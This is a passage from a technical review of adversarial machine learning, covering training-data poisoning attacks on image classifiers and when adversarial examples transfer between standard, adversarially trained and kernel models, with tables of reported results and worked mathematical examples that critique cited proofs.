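Here $X_V$ and $Y_V$ are the clean images and their labels, and $t$ is the training time at which the attacker wants the damage to occur. The attacker can differentiate this expression with respect to the perturbations and improve them step by step. The formula gives the average prediction over random initializations, so the attack isn't tailored to one set of weights.

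Yuan and Wu report that the altered images spoil the training of a wide range of models, including fully connected and convolutional networks trained with different optimizers and loss functions. In their 2026 survey, Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested this attack and several others on CIFAR-10. They used standard training for a pretrained ResNet-50 and adversarial training for a VGG19, and measured accuracy on clean test images. They also fitted a linear classifier to the altered training images to see how easily it could separate them. The accuracies are in percent.

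| Training images | ResNet-50, standard | VGG19, adversarial | Linear classifier on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | about 85 | 48.04 |
| Neural Tangent Generalization Attack | 55.32 | 83.41 | 99.79 |
| Error-maximizing | 76.56 | 85.11 | 76.12 |
| Error-minimizing | 30.76 | 72.41 | 99.98 |
| Autoregressive | 57.95 | 79.94 | 48.75 |

The error-maximizing attack uses ordinary adversarial examples of a fixed network, with their correct labels. The error-minimizing attack adds patterns that make each image very easy to classify, so that the network learns little else. The autoregressive attack adds patterns that a linear classifier can't detect.

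The kernel attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary adversarial examples did, but less than the error-minimizing attack. It is also slow. In one comparison it took 5.2 hours, while the error-maximizing attack took half an hour. Adversarial training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, as would be expected if the attack adds a useful but non-robust feature to the training images. A linear method for removing such features raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 40.78% to 82.21%.

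Hapuarachchi and Xiong review earlier work that found the attack ineffective against SimCLR. This resembles the finding that non-robust features lose most of their value when networks learn without labels. Both findings suggest that a network learns faint patterns mainly when its training objective rewards them.

The attack works across architectures, which shows that very different networks can learn the same planted pattern. It doesn't show that they would learn the same features from natural images, which have no such easy pattern. The autoregressive attack shows that a planted pattern can be harmful without being linearly separable, so linear separability may explain why the kernel attack works, but such attacks don't require it in general.

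Hapuarachchi and Xiong nevertheless suggest that the tangent kernel may explain why both this attack and test-time kernel perturbations transfer between models. But their own experiments all alter the training data, and for test-time perturbations they rely on *The NTK Adversary*, another paper by Tsilivis and Kempe. In the wide-network study, Tsilivis and Kempe claim only that perturbations transfer "at least for models with the same architecture". Initial kernels failed on ResNets, which suggests that using the tangent kernel is not enough to make test-time attacks transfer.

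## Transfer between adversarially trained networks

If adversarial training makes networks rely on robust features, two adversarially trained networks should rely on much the same ones, because they can use only patterns that survive a perturbation. Attacks should then transfer well between them. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, which is enough to cause a misclassification on images where the feature gives only weak evidence for the correct class. Networks that share the feature should be vulnerable to the same changes on many of the same images.

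The idea goes back to *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which used slightly robust networks as sources for targeted transfer attacks. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) made the broader claim that similarity between architectures increases with robustness.

Four recent studies have tested transfer on many more models. In all four, robust networks were better sources than standard ones when the target was also robust. The results for standard targets differ between studies, and the difference helps show what robust networks share.

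### Comparing what networks are sensitive to

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared networks' input gradients after reducing them to "adversarial sensitivity maps". For each pixel value $j$ of an image, with loss gradient $g_j$, the map contains

$$m_j = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_j) & \text{if } |g_j| > 10^{-5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

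The similarity of two networks is the cosine similarity of their maps, averaged over 100 images. Suppose two gradients over six pixel values, in units of $10^{-5}$, are (5, −3, 0.4, 0.2, 2, −0.1) and (4, −2, 0.3, −6, −3, 0.5). Their maps are (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0). Both maps are nonzero at three pixels, with the same sign at two and opposite signs at one, so their cosine similarity is $(2 - 1)/\sqrt{3 \times 4} \approx 0.29$. Two networks that are sensitive to the same pixels but in unrelated directions would score about zero.

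Wang and colleagues used standard and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). Similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks and near zero in every other pairing, including pairs of standard networks.

A weakness of the fixed threshold is that it makes the measure depend partly on the size of the gradients, which varies with a network's confidence. If we divide the first gradient above by 4, for example, its direction stays the same, but only one entry exceeds the threshold, and the similarity between the old and new maps is just 0.58.

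The threshold probably didn't create this pattern, though, because *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found a similar pattern using ordinary cosine similarity on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust sources than to those of standard sources, even when the robust networks had very different architectures and sizes.

Evidence from internal representations points the same way. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested how far networks share invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a network's representation unchanged. It compared two ResNets and two VGGs (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. The ResNets shared many invariances with each other after standard training, and even networks with different architectures did after adversarial training. However,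 two networks can ignore the same changes and still use different features. If both respond to only the same ten directions in image space, their gradients must be combinations of those directions, but the gradients could still point opposite ways.

Positive gradient similarity is better evidence, but it could arise either because robust networks learned more features in common or because they dropped features they don't share. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an individual part perpendicular to both the common part and the other networks' individual parts. If the individual parts have length 3, the gradients of two networks have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If adversarial training shrinks the individual parts to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.5, although the common part hasn't changed.

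Under this second account, a robust source and a standard target would have a similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.1 for two standard networks. Robust networks should therefore be better sources than standard networks against standard targets too.

### Small perturbations rarely transfer, even between robust networks

Wang and colleagues ran PGD with $\epsilon = 4/255$ on 500 images that every network classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fooled the target. The diagonal entries give the success rate when the source is also the target.

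| Robust source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

The average success rate between different robust networks is only 5.8%, but this is still far higher than when the source is a standard network. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on just 0.4% of images, despite the shared architecture, while those from the three other robust networks fooled it on about 7%. The vulnerable images are therefore not simply ones that any perturbation of this size would push over the decision boundary.

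Whether 5.8% counts as strong transfer depends on the comparison. Examples made from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one at almost the same rate, 5.6%, yet Wang and colleagues describe that transfer as weak. They divide each success rate by the success rate of PGD run directly on the target, since robust targets are hard to fool in any case. By this measure, transfer between robust networks averages about 18%, while transfer from the robust to the standard ResNet-50 stays at 5.6% because PGD fools the standard network on every image.

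The division makes sense if the question is what the networks share. If the loss is roughly linear and images' distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly, the normalized rate for a robust target estimates the strength of the transferred attack relative to the target's own. We would expect a strength of 18% if the two gradients had the same sign on about 59% of equally important pixel values. The gradients align modestly more than chance, but most of what makes each robust network vulnerable is specific to that network.

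Robust networks can be much more alike when their training is similar. Wang and colleagues also tested three robust versions of the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They connected each encoder to the same language model, which answered questions about images. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, perturbations made using the encoder FARE fooled the SimCLIP system on 11.6% of questions, while those made using SimCLIP itself fooled it on 12.8%. Perturbations transferred in either direction between the third encoder, TeCoA, and the other two succeeded about half as often as those made using the target's own encoder.

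Shared components can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations from the standard CLIP encoder fooled the robust systems on at most 0.6% of questions. The training objective may matter more. FARE and SimCLIP learn robustness without labels, while TeCoA uses class names. The earlier finding that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained with different methods also suggests this.

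### The disagreement over standard targets

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used standard and adversarially trained versions of 12 ImageNet architectures, with four small ones as sources and eight larger ones as targets. It attacked 2,000 images with $\epsilon = 16/255$. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on 78 CIFAR-10 targets with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 85 ImageNet targets with $\epsilon = 4/255$. Its robust models come from RobustBench, a public benchmark, and some use defenses other than adversarial training.

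The table shows the average drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points. In the results from Fenaux and colleagues, the robust source is the one with median robustness.

| Study | Standard to standard | Robust to standard | Standard to robust | Robust to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
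| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks made from robust networks reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on robust and standard targets. The robust targets ended with lower accuracy, 13.2% compared with 26.6%, but they also started about 14 points lower on clean images. Awad and colleagues emphasize that robust networks are best at attacking one another, but they base this on final accuracy, which was lowest for this combination.

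In this study, adversarial examples made from robust networks did more damage than those made from standard networks, against both robust and standard targets, as the second account predicts. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite for standard targets, where examples from standard networks did three to four times as much damage as those from robust networks.

The *RobustBlack* experiments, which used $\epsilon = 4/255$ on 5,000 ImageNet images, support Fenaux and colleagues. Replacing standard sources with robust ones lowered the average success rate against a standard ResNet-50 by 35.2 percentage points. Against robust targets, it raised the rate by about 6.4 points. The fairest single comparison is an attack called GHOST, which varies one source network at random while computing the perturbation. With two sources of the same architecture, one standard and one robust, it gave these success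 rates:

| Target | Standard source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |

At small perturbation sizes, standard networks must share something that robust networks lack. If adversarial training only removed quirks unique to each network, adversarial examples made from robust networks would have transferred better in every case. The shared non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would explain this result.

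This seems to conflict with the near-zero sensitivity similarity that Wang and colleagues found between standard networks. But their four architectures are very different, while the source and the standard target in the GHOST comparison are both types of ResNet. Standard networks may share non-robust features mainly with networks of similar architecture. A gradient at a single point can also be noisy, so comparing raw gradients may understate how much two standard networks have in common. With a standard ResNet-50 as the source, PGD fooled the other standard networks on 2.8% of images, while an attack designed for transfer fooled them on 14.3%.

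The full results of Awad and colleagues also show that related architectures matter. The robust version of a source beat the standard version in 27 of 32 pairings with standard targets. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as DenseNet121 attacking DenseNet201. A fourth was EfficientNet-B0 attacking MobileNetV3, which borrows elements of EfficientNet's design.

The LGV attack trains the source for a few more epochs at a high learning rate before computing perturbations. Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues both suspect that this weakens the source's robustness. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues compared LGV with VNI-FGSM, which leaves the source unchanged. Starting from the same robust network, VNI-FGSM lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 23.8 points and that of robust targets by 17.2, while LGV lowered them by 85.9 and 6.4 points. This is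 close to a controlled experiment because the architecture was the same. During the extra training, the source seems to have lost features that robust networks share and gained features that standard networks share.

### Why perturbation size might reverse the result

The conflicting studies differ most obviously in the size of the perturbation. Awad and colleagues allowed four times as much change per pixel as the other ImageNet experiments. A non-robust feature is easy to reverse, and increasing the perturbation after that may gain little. A robust feature barely changes under a small perturbation but can collapse under a large one.

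In a simple example, a standard target's output is $x_1 + \mathrm{sign}(x_2)$, where $x_1$ is robust and $x_2$ is non-robust. The correct label is +1. Half the images have $x_1 = 0.5$, half have $x_1 = 1.5$, and all have $x_2 = 0.1$. A standard source attacks only $x_2$, and a robust source attacks only $x_1$. They fool the target on these shares of images:

| Source | $\epsilon = 0.7$ | $\epsilon = 2.8$ |
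|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 50% |
| Robust | 0% | 100% |

The PGD results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. When $\epsilon$ rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the success rate of examples made from a standard ResNet-50 against three other standard networks rose only from 2.8% to 6.2%, while the average rate between robust networks rose from 5.8% to 37.2%. At 16/255, examples made from a robust Swin-B fooled standard networks on 78.5% of images.

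Wang and colleagues warn that an attack this large may succeed by damaging the image in ways that confuse any classifier. Size alone can't explain the transfer, since the standard ResNet-50's perturbations were just as large and mostly failed. But perturbations from a robust network may alter content that people can see. If so, their transfer would show only that most classifiers use an image's visible content.

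The studies also differ in how robust their networks are. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist perturbations of only 2/255. PGD with $\epsilon = 5/255$ reduced the robust targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 they had almost no robustness left. Awad and colleagues' source networks were closer to the slightly robust networks of Springer and colleagues than to the highly robust ones in *RobustBlack*. Slightly robust networks may retain some non-robust features that standard targets use, or they may be better sources because they are smoother.

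Awad and colleagues also used a different attack, the momentum integrated gradient attack (MIG), which averages gradients over versions of the image with different brightness. They attribute its success across architectures partly to "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks computing the same function give the same result. Ordinary gradients also have this property, so it can't explain why MIG transfers better than PGD. The averaging is a more likely reason.

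None of the studies varied these factors separately. One could train the same architectures to resist perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then attack the same standard targets with each source at several values of $\epsilon$. If the example above is right, the more robust sources should outperform the standard ones only at the larger values of $\epsilon$.

### Does a more robust source transfer better?

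If networks become more alike as they become more robust, adversarial examples made from the most robust sources should transfer best to robust targets. Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They ranked 68 defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the ranking into ten equal groups, and chose one model at random from each. They used these ten as sources to attack the other defended models with all nine attacks. For each attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that a source's robustness is not a significant factor.

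Ten sources are too few to rule out a relationship between a source's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transfer. With a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. Transfer may also improve a great deal with some robustness and then level off, which such a correlation could miss. In the study's main CIFAR-10 comparison, VNI-FGSM examples made on the least robust source lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 10.3 points, compared with 17.2 for the median source and 15.6 for the most robust one. Three other attacks, including AutoAttack, followed a similar pattern.

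A more robust source might also share more features with the target but produce weaker attacks, as the centered ResNets did, and these two effects could cancel out. Fenaux and colleagues didn't measure gradient similarity, which could have separated them.

Architecture still affects how well adversarial examples transfer between robust networks. In the results of Awad and colleagues, examples made on one robust convolutional network reduced another's accuracy to 9.0% on average, and the one pairing of robust transformers gave 6.9%. Between the two types of architecture, the target's accuracy was 19.3% or 23.8%, depending on which type was the source. The single transformer source was small, which may explain part of the gap, but we would expect architecture to matter less if adversarial training alone determined the features.

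### What attribution maps can show

Awad and colleagues explain their results with attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction. They used integrated gradients, which with a black image as the starting point gives pixel value $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\frac{k}{s}\,x\right)$$

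The sum averages the network's gradient over $s = 20$ steps from black to the full image. For a photograph of an ostrich, the map of an adversarially trained DenseNet121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the standard version's map emphasized feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues conclude that robust networks focus on the same meaningful regions, which makes them vulnerable to the same perturbations.

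This is a plausible explanation, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They cover a few examples, and the study does not measure how similar different networks' maps are. The factor $x_i$ also makes every network's map resemble the photograph, since black pixels always get a score of zero and bright ones tend to get larger scores.

Even a perfect match in location would not show that two networks use the same feature. Suppose two networks depend only on the same two pixels, each with the value 1. The first computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the second computes $-2x_1 + 3x_2$. Both output 1, and a map of the size of each contribution would highlight the same two pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, an FGSM perturbation computed on the first network fools it by lowering its output to −0.5, but makes the second network more confident by raising its output to 2.5.

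The maps are also not independent of the transfer results, because MIG builds its perturbations from integrated gradients. A more convincing test would compare the signed attributions of many pairs of networks on a large set of images, then check whether a different attack, such as PGD, transfers best between the most similar pairs. The gradient comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues come closer to this test, since gradients show the direction in which each pixel affects the output.

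### What a tangent kernel could add

None of the four studies bases its analysis on tangent kernels. Kernels could help show whether two networks' gradients differ because the networks have different features or weight the same features differently.

The test proposed earlier, which fits one network's kernel to another's outputs and compares their input gradients, would be most informative if it fitted a standard network's kernel to a robust network's outputs. Adversarial examples made from robust networks transfer poorly to standard networks at small perturbation sizes, but the frozen-kernel experiments of Loo and colleagues suggest that a standard network's kernel can support a fairly robust classifier. A close match between the gradients would mean that the standard network already has the robust features but relies more on others. If the gradients differed even though the kernel fitted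 the outputs accurately, that would suggest that adversarial training had created features the standard network lacks.

Attacking groups of kernel features, as suggested earlier for infinite-width kernels, would show whether robust networks share features beyond the large-scale, visible content of images.

These measurements are feasible on a modest scale. For one output of a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters, the Gram matrix of 500 images requires 500 parameter gradients, which take up about 51 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Making attacks from the kernel would take more computation, because the attacker also has to differentiate the parameter gradients with respect to the image.

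## Simple classifiers in which transfer can be proved or ruled out

Experiments on trained networks measure how often adversarial examples transfer, but proofs about simpler classifiers can sometimes establish whether they must. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) considered the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate on a task and both easy to fool, adversarial examples made on one will fool the other. They proved a version of this for some classifiers, then built a task on which it is false.

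### A direction that fools every accurate linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier with output $w \cdot x + b$ is correct on every training example, so that $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$ for all $i$. Give each example a weight $a_i \ge 0$, with the same positive total for the two classes, and let

$$v = \sum_i a_i y_i x_i$$

This vector points from an average of the negative examples to an average of the positive ones. Because the two totals are equal, the bias $b$ cancels, and

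$$w \cdot v = \sum_i a_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

Moving a positive example along $-v$, or a negative one along $v$, therefore always pushes the output toward the wrong answer, and a long enough step fools the classifier. The proof assumes only that the classifier is accurate, so it holds however the classifier was trained.

Tramèr and colleagues weight all examples in a class equally, so $v$ is the difference between the class means. If the classes are balanced, then for any accurate linear classifier, the average distance from an example to the decision boundary along $v$ is half the distance between the means. When the means are close together, a small perturbation along $v$ fools all such classifiers on many inputs.

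*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) uses the direction of the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. This classifier's weight vector also has the form of $v$. The paper extends the result to linear classifiers trained on independent samples. If the samples are large and each classifier is confident and correct on most of its own data, one direction very probably fools both classifiers on most of the training examples.

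An attack on one classifier can miss a direction that would fool both it and another classifier. Suppose there is a positive example at (0, 1), a negative one at (0, −1), and two classifiers with outputs $A = x_1 + 0.01x_2$ and $B = -x_1 + 0.01x_2$. Both classify the two examples correctly. The shortest attack on $A$ moves the positive example about 0.01, almost straight to the left, which makes $B$ more confident in the correct label. Moving the example straight down fools both classifiers, but it has to move a distance of 1, about 100 times farther.

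No single step length is enough for every training example and every classifier that separates the data, although Charles and colleagues state that one is. If we add a positive example at (10, 1), the max-margin direction is still vertical, but $A$'s output there is 10.01 and falls by only 0.01 per unit moved in that direction. The step has to be longer than 1,001 to change $A$'s classification, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the required step even longer.

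### Class means and networks

A network is a linear classifier on its last hidden layer, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, so the same argument applies to the class means of $\phi(x)$. However, an attacker can change $\phi(x)$ only by changing $x$. Tramèr and colleagues consider moving the input along the difference between the input class means. They prove that if this moves $\phi(x)$ closely enough along the difference between its own class means, the perturbation fools the network "with non-zero probability", which is a weak guarantee.

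Their condition is also too lenient. If $\Delta$ is the cosine between $w$ and the difference of the means of $\phi$, the proof assumes that $w$, scaled to length 1, has a component of at most $1-\Delta$ in any direction perpendicular to that difference. The correct limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. For example, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis and a perpendicular component of 0.8, which exceeds the assumed limit of 0.4. For the quadratic classifier in their experiment, with $\Delta = 0.51$, the correction raises the allowance for perpendicular movement of $\phi(x)$ from 0.96 to 1.69 times the size of that movement. Their claim that every accurate quadratic classifier is vulnerable on this task would have to be checked again.

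The measurements don't depend on the theorem. The task was to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 4, or about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the class-mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

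This attack uses only two averages over the data and no source model, yet it works to some extent on four kinds of classifier. All four evidently respond to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This shared feature is rather obvious, and some of the perturbed images show a faint "ghost" digit.

### Accurate models with different weaknesses

To find a case in which transfer fails, Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the center of each image of a 3 or 7, so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear classifier ignores them, but a quadratic classifier can multiply them and predict the label perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled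 the other.

Four training points are enough to reproduce this with kernel machines. The points (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2, −0.2) have label +1, and (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2) have label −1. Kernel regression with the linear kernel $x \cdot x'$ gives $5x_1$, while the quadratic kernel $(x \cdot x')^2$ gives $25x_2x_3$. Both fit all the labels exactly. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the first point can be attacked as follows:

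| Input | Linear machine | Quadratic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed: (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on the linear machine: (−0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Attack on the quadratic machine: (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both attacks: (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An attack on the quadratic machine must reverse the sign of exactly one of the last two coordinates, because reversing both leaves the sign of their product unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead describe flipping both pixels. FGSM also reverses both signs here, moving both coordinates to −0.1, and the output stays positive at 0.25.

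The two machines had the same inputs and labels, and each found a useful, non-robust feature that the other didn't use. This doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who claim only that models are likely to learn similar features. But that similarity has to be tested, since it doesn't follow from the models being accurate and fragile.

The models above are of different types, but Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that networks with the same architecture can also fail to share weaknesses. Their small linear networks receive evidence for each of several classes and pick the class with the most. The evidence passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, for example two dimensions for seven classes, so the directions that represent the classes overlap. An attacker can exploit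 the overlap by making small changes to the evidence for many classes at once.

All the networks were more than 95% accurate. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations, which made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, raised it to 98%.

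Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to similar internal geometry, but in these networks the geometry largely determines the function each network computes. If $v_i$ is the direction for class $i$, evidence for class $j$ changes the score of class $i$ roughly in proportion to $v_i \cdot v_j$. Two networks with the same inner products therefore compute nearly the same function, and that alone would explain the transfer.

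### ReLU networks and an apparent asymmetry

Charles and colleagues also prove a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks that have nonnegative output weights and label an input +1 when the output exceeds a threshold. For any training example $x_-$ labeled −1 and any $x_+$ labeled +1, the direction $x_+ - x_-$ is adversarial for every such network that fits the training data, at every input the network labels −1.

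The proof uses convexity. Each hidden unit computes a convex function of the input, and a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex. The inputs with outputs below the threshold therefore form a convex region, which is an intersection of half-spaces. Since $x_+$ is outside the region, at least one of these half-spaces contains $x_-$ but not $x_+$. Moving far enough in the direction $x_+ - x_-$ from any point in the region therefore leads out of that half-space, and so out of the region.

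A linear classifier's negative region is a half-space, which is convex too, so this direction also fools every linear classifier that fits the data. The max-margin direction, on the other hand, fools the linear classifiers but can fail on a ReLU network. The counterexample printed in the paper gives all three of its training points the same label, but a small change repairs it. Let (−1, 1) and (1, 1) be positive and (0, −1) negative, and let the network compute

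$$f(x) = \max(x_1 - 0.5,\, 0) + \max(-x_1 - 0.5,\, 0)$$

with label +1 if $f(x) > 0$. The max-margin classifier is the sign of $x_2$. Starting from (0, −1), an attacker has to go this far to fool each model:

| Direction | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the max-margin direction | 1 | never |
| (1, 2), toward a positive example | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| (1, 0), the shortest attack on the network | never | 0.5 |

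Charles and colleagues summarize their result as showing that adversarial perturbations for ReLU networks transfer to linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold. This is too general, because the last row shows that the network's shortest attack doesn't affect the linear classifier at all. The asymmetry holds for the particular directions in the theorems, but not for every attack computed on each model.

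The theorem also does not limit the size of the perturbation. Starting from $x_-$, the full step turns the image into $x_+$, which actually belongs to the other class. The theorem also excludes the wide networks that Tsilivis and Kempe attacked, because about half of those networks' output weights are −1.

Experiments show some asymmetry in transfer. Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Adversarial examples from the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random perturbations of the same size did, while those from the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than random ones did. This may be partly because the networks were harder to fool in general.

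### What theory says about kernel models

The main robustness results for kernel models concern how easily an attacker can fool a single model, and none of them implies transfer.

For regression with noisy labels, the theorem on exact fitting in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* gives a lower bound on the error under attack. The bound grows in proportion to $\log(n r^d)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $r$ is the size of the perturbation. Up to a constant, $n r^d$ is the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The attacker can move the input onto the one with the noisiest label, and a model that fits the data exactly reproduces that label. With normally distributed noise, the largest label error is typically about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 examples and about 3.9 among 10,000.

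If we add a suitably narrow spike to the tangent kernel, the fitted function's error on clean data goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but its error under attack still diverges. Stopping training early avoids this divergence because the model hasn't yet fitted the noise. In experiments with synthetic data and a medical dataset, the error under attack first fell and then rose as training continued, although in higher dimensions it leveled off instead of diverging.

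Two models that fit the same noisy labels could therefore share adversarial examples without sharing a useful feature, a possibility that Nakkiran's black and white images also raised. If the models trained on separate samples, the noise would differ and this cause of transfer would disappear. Shared label noise can't matter much for small perturbations of photographs, though, because images have thousands of dimensions and other training images are almost never close enough for a small perturbation to reach.

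Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study models with many input dimensions. They measure the sensitivity of a model at a test input $z$ as

$$S(z) = \|z\|_2\, \|\nabla_z f(z)\|_2$$

To first order, a perturbation 1% as long as the input can change the output by up to $0.01\,S(z)$. A robust model's sensitivity should stay bounded as the problem grows.

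Earlier work showed that any model that fits $N$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $Nd$ parameters to be robust, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10. Bombari and colleagues prove that this is not always enough. In a random-feature model, which has a fixed random first layer and trains only the output weights, sensitivity grows at least as fast as $N^{1/6}$ however many units the model has. This holds for a broad class of smooth activation functions, including tanh. About $Nd$ parameters are enough for tangent-kernel models with an even activation function, which gives $u$ and $-u$ the same value.

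Bombari and colleagues' result, that a tangent-kernel model can fit noisy labels and still be robust, is compatible with the theorem on exact fitting. That theorem assumes a fixed dimension, so training examples crowd together as their number grows, and it concerns the worst point within the allowed distance. Bombari and colleagues let the dimension grow too and measure the gradient at a typical test input. Their positive result also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because ReLU is not an even function.

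The architecture can make a kernel model fragile as well. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers whose output stays the same when an image shifts horizontally or vertically, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. A linear classifier of this kind must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's average brightness.

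In the simplest case that Singla and colleagues study, each class has one image, a white or a black dot on a gray background. Relative to the gray, the dot has a brightness of +1 or −1 and every other pixel is 0. In a 32-by-32 image, a classifier that uses only the dot's pixel withstands any change of less than 1 per pixel. The shift-invariant classifier adds up all 1,024 pixels, so an attacker can reverse its answer by changing each one by slightly more than 1/1,024. Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide fully connected and shift-invariant networks also have linear decision boundaries in this case, so their kernels show the same difference in robustness. They report that shift invariance also reduces robustness on real datasets with realistic architectures.

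The attack on the shift-invariant classifier doesn't transfer to the other classifier because it changes the dot by only about a thousandth. So two kernels can give models that are both accurate on the same images but have quite different weaknesses.

### Shared functions and shared representations

When two models compute the same function, every attack on the input transfers, but Gupta and colleagues proved that attacks on their internal representations need not transfer. If the representations have 512 dimensions and differ by a random rotation, the chance that an attack keeps at least a fifth of its effect on the second model is below one in 10,000.

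The experiment testing this distinction used ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. A single perturbation had to make a network assign 20 CIFAR-10 images from one class to a different, chosen class. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. Hidden-layer perturbations were far less successful on those networks, although first-layer ones sometimes transferred.

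The input perturbations may have been large enough to add visible content. The smallest bound was 0.25, which is about eight times the usual $8/255$ if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Transfer of perturbations that large would be weak evidence of shared non-robust features.

The failure of the hidden-layer attacks is also weak evidence that the networks learned different features. Two networks could learn the same features but store them in a different order, so a perturbation of unit 17 in one network would affect an unrelated feature in the other. The rotation in the proof doesn't change the kernel, because rotating two vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged, so the two models have the same kernel features in different coordinates.

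An attack on the first model's representation works on the second if we translate it. If the second representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, the perturbation $\delta$ becomes $Q^{-1}\delta$ and has exactly its original effect. For real networks, we could estimate the translation by fitting a linear map between the two networks' activations on clean images. If translated perturbations transferred, the networks would share features up to a linear mixture. If only attacks on the input transferred, the networks would be sensitive to similar changes in the image, but their representations would not be so closely related.

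## Smoother source models as a rival explanation

Under the rival explanation, adversarial examples transfer when the source model's gradient is clean and stable, whatever features the source and target have learned. This explanation builds on the fact that a source with an erratic gradient can produce weak attacks even on a target that has learned the same features.

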